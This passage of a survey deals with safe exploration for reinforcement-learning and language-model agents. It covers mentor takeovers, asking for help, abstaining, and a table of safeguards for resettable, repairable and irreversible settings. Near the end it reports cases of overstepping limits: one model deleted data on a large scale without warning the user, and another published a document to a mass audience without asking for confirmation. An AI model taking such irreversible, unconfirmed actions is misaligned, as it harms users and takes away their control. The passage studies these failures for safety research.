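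Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address this gap in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent's beliefs allow for a reward of −L. Suppose L is 99 and the agent expects an average of 0.9 from its current behaviour. It then rejects any new plan that it thinks has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading permanently to −99, even if the plan would otherwise bring the maximum of 1. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and at random times for exploration.

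Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor, and that its own policy won't be the first to cause an event with a simple enough description. The policy could still be the first to cause a dangerous event that takes a long description. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, and it needs a lot of supervision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the proof has a mentor control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and 4% around the trillionth, not counting safety takeovers.

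Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it knows. Assuming that knowledge transfers between similar situations, they prove that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of requests both fall towards zero, without resets. But learning can be very slow. Ignoring smaller factors, halving the bound on average loss takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. That is 16 times as many for one dimension and about 4 million times for ten.

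An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either act, gaining at most 1 but risking unlimited losses, or abstain, which earns 0 and from which it learns nothing. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first turn can have infinite expected loss. Their cautious algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and its average loss per step approaches zero if the mix of situations stays fixed. When every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee this, and the agent should always abstain. The approach depends on having a harmless way to abstain, such as a robot standing still, which a car at speed may not have.

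### Agents not built as meta-learners

These problems may also affect agents that designers did not deliberately train to adapt. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning usually meets the conditions for RL², because the agent sees signs of reward and of its own past actions, has some form of memory, and faces a range of tasks. Even a single maze provides a range of tasks if the starting position varies, and an agent without internal memory may be able to store information in its surroundings.

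Such training can produce a learned explorer, but it doesn't always. Norman and Clune's RL² agents met all these conditions, and most still learned never to explore in the deceptive bandit. But Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agent did about as well when trained without credit across episodes, so designers can't assume that scoring each attempt separately will prevent exploration.

The mismatch over resets can also affect agents that don't learn within a task. If a program restores a coding agent's files after every training attempt, the agent's reward never reflects damage that would have lasted beyond that attempt. This is also an inference, but some language-model agents take irreversible steps too readily. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one model that deleted data on a large scale without warning the user, and another, Gemini 3 Flash, that published a document to a mass audience without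 asking for confirmation. Both models were following instructions rather than exploring, but these cases suggest that designers can't rely on a model to ask a mentor for help unprompted.

Gathering information can be irreversible. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built text worlds in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once, but can't change anything it has read. In a quarter to three quarters of episodes, four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a record that locked the fact they needed to change. A reminder on every record prevented most of these mistakes, except in GPT-4o-mini. The rule is artificial, but the results show that even an inspection that looks harmless needs a safety check.

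### Matching training to the setting

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on accounting and constraints. It is a judgement based on separate lines of evidence, because no experiment has compared all these combinations.

| Setting | Accounting during training | Safeguards in use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resettable**, such as a simulator | Masked accounting or a separate explore policy | Keep the explore policy inside the resettable environment | The reset fails to restore everything |
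| **Costly but repairable**, such as a robot that bumps into furniture | Count every attempt, use realistic trial lengths and record harm as a separate cost | Harm budgets, a safety filter and a starting policy known to be safe | Early attempts do the most harm, or the usual option turns bad unnoticed |
| **Irreversible**, such as surgery | Count every attempt and don't undo damage between episodes, but don't rely on reward alone | Safe inspection, a mentor for unfamiliar situations, or abstaining | The agent misses an unfamiliar danger, or no harmless action exists |
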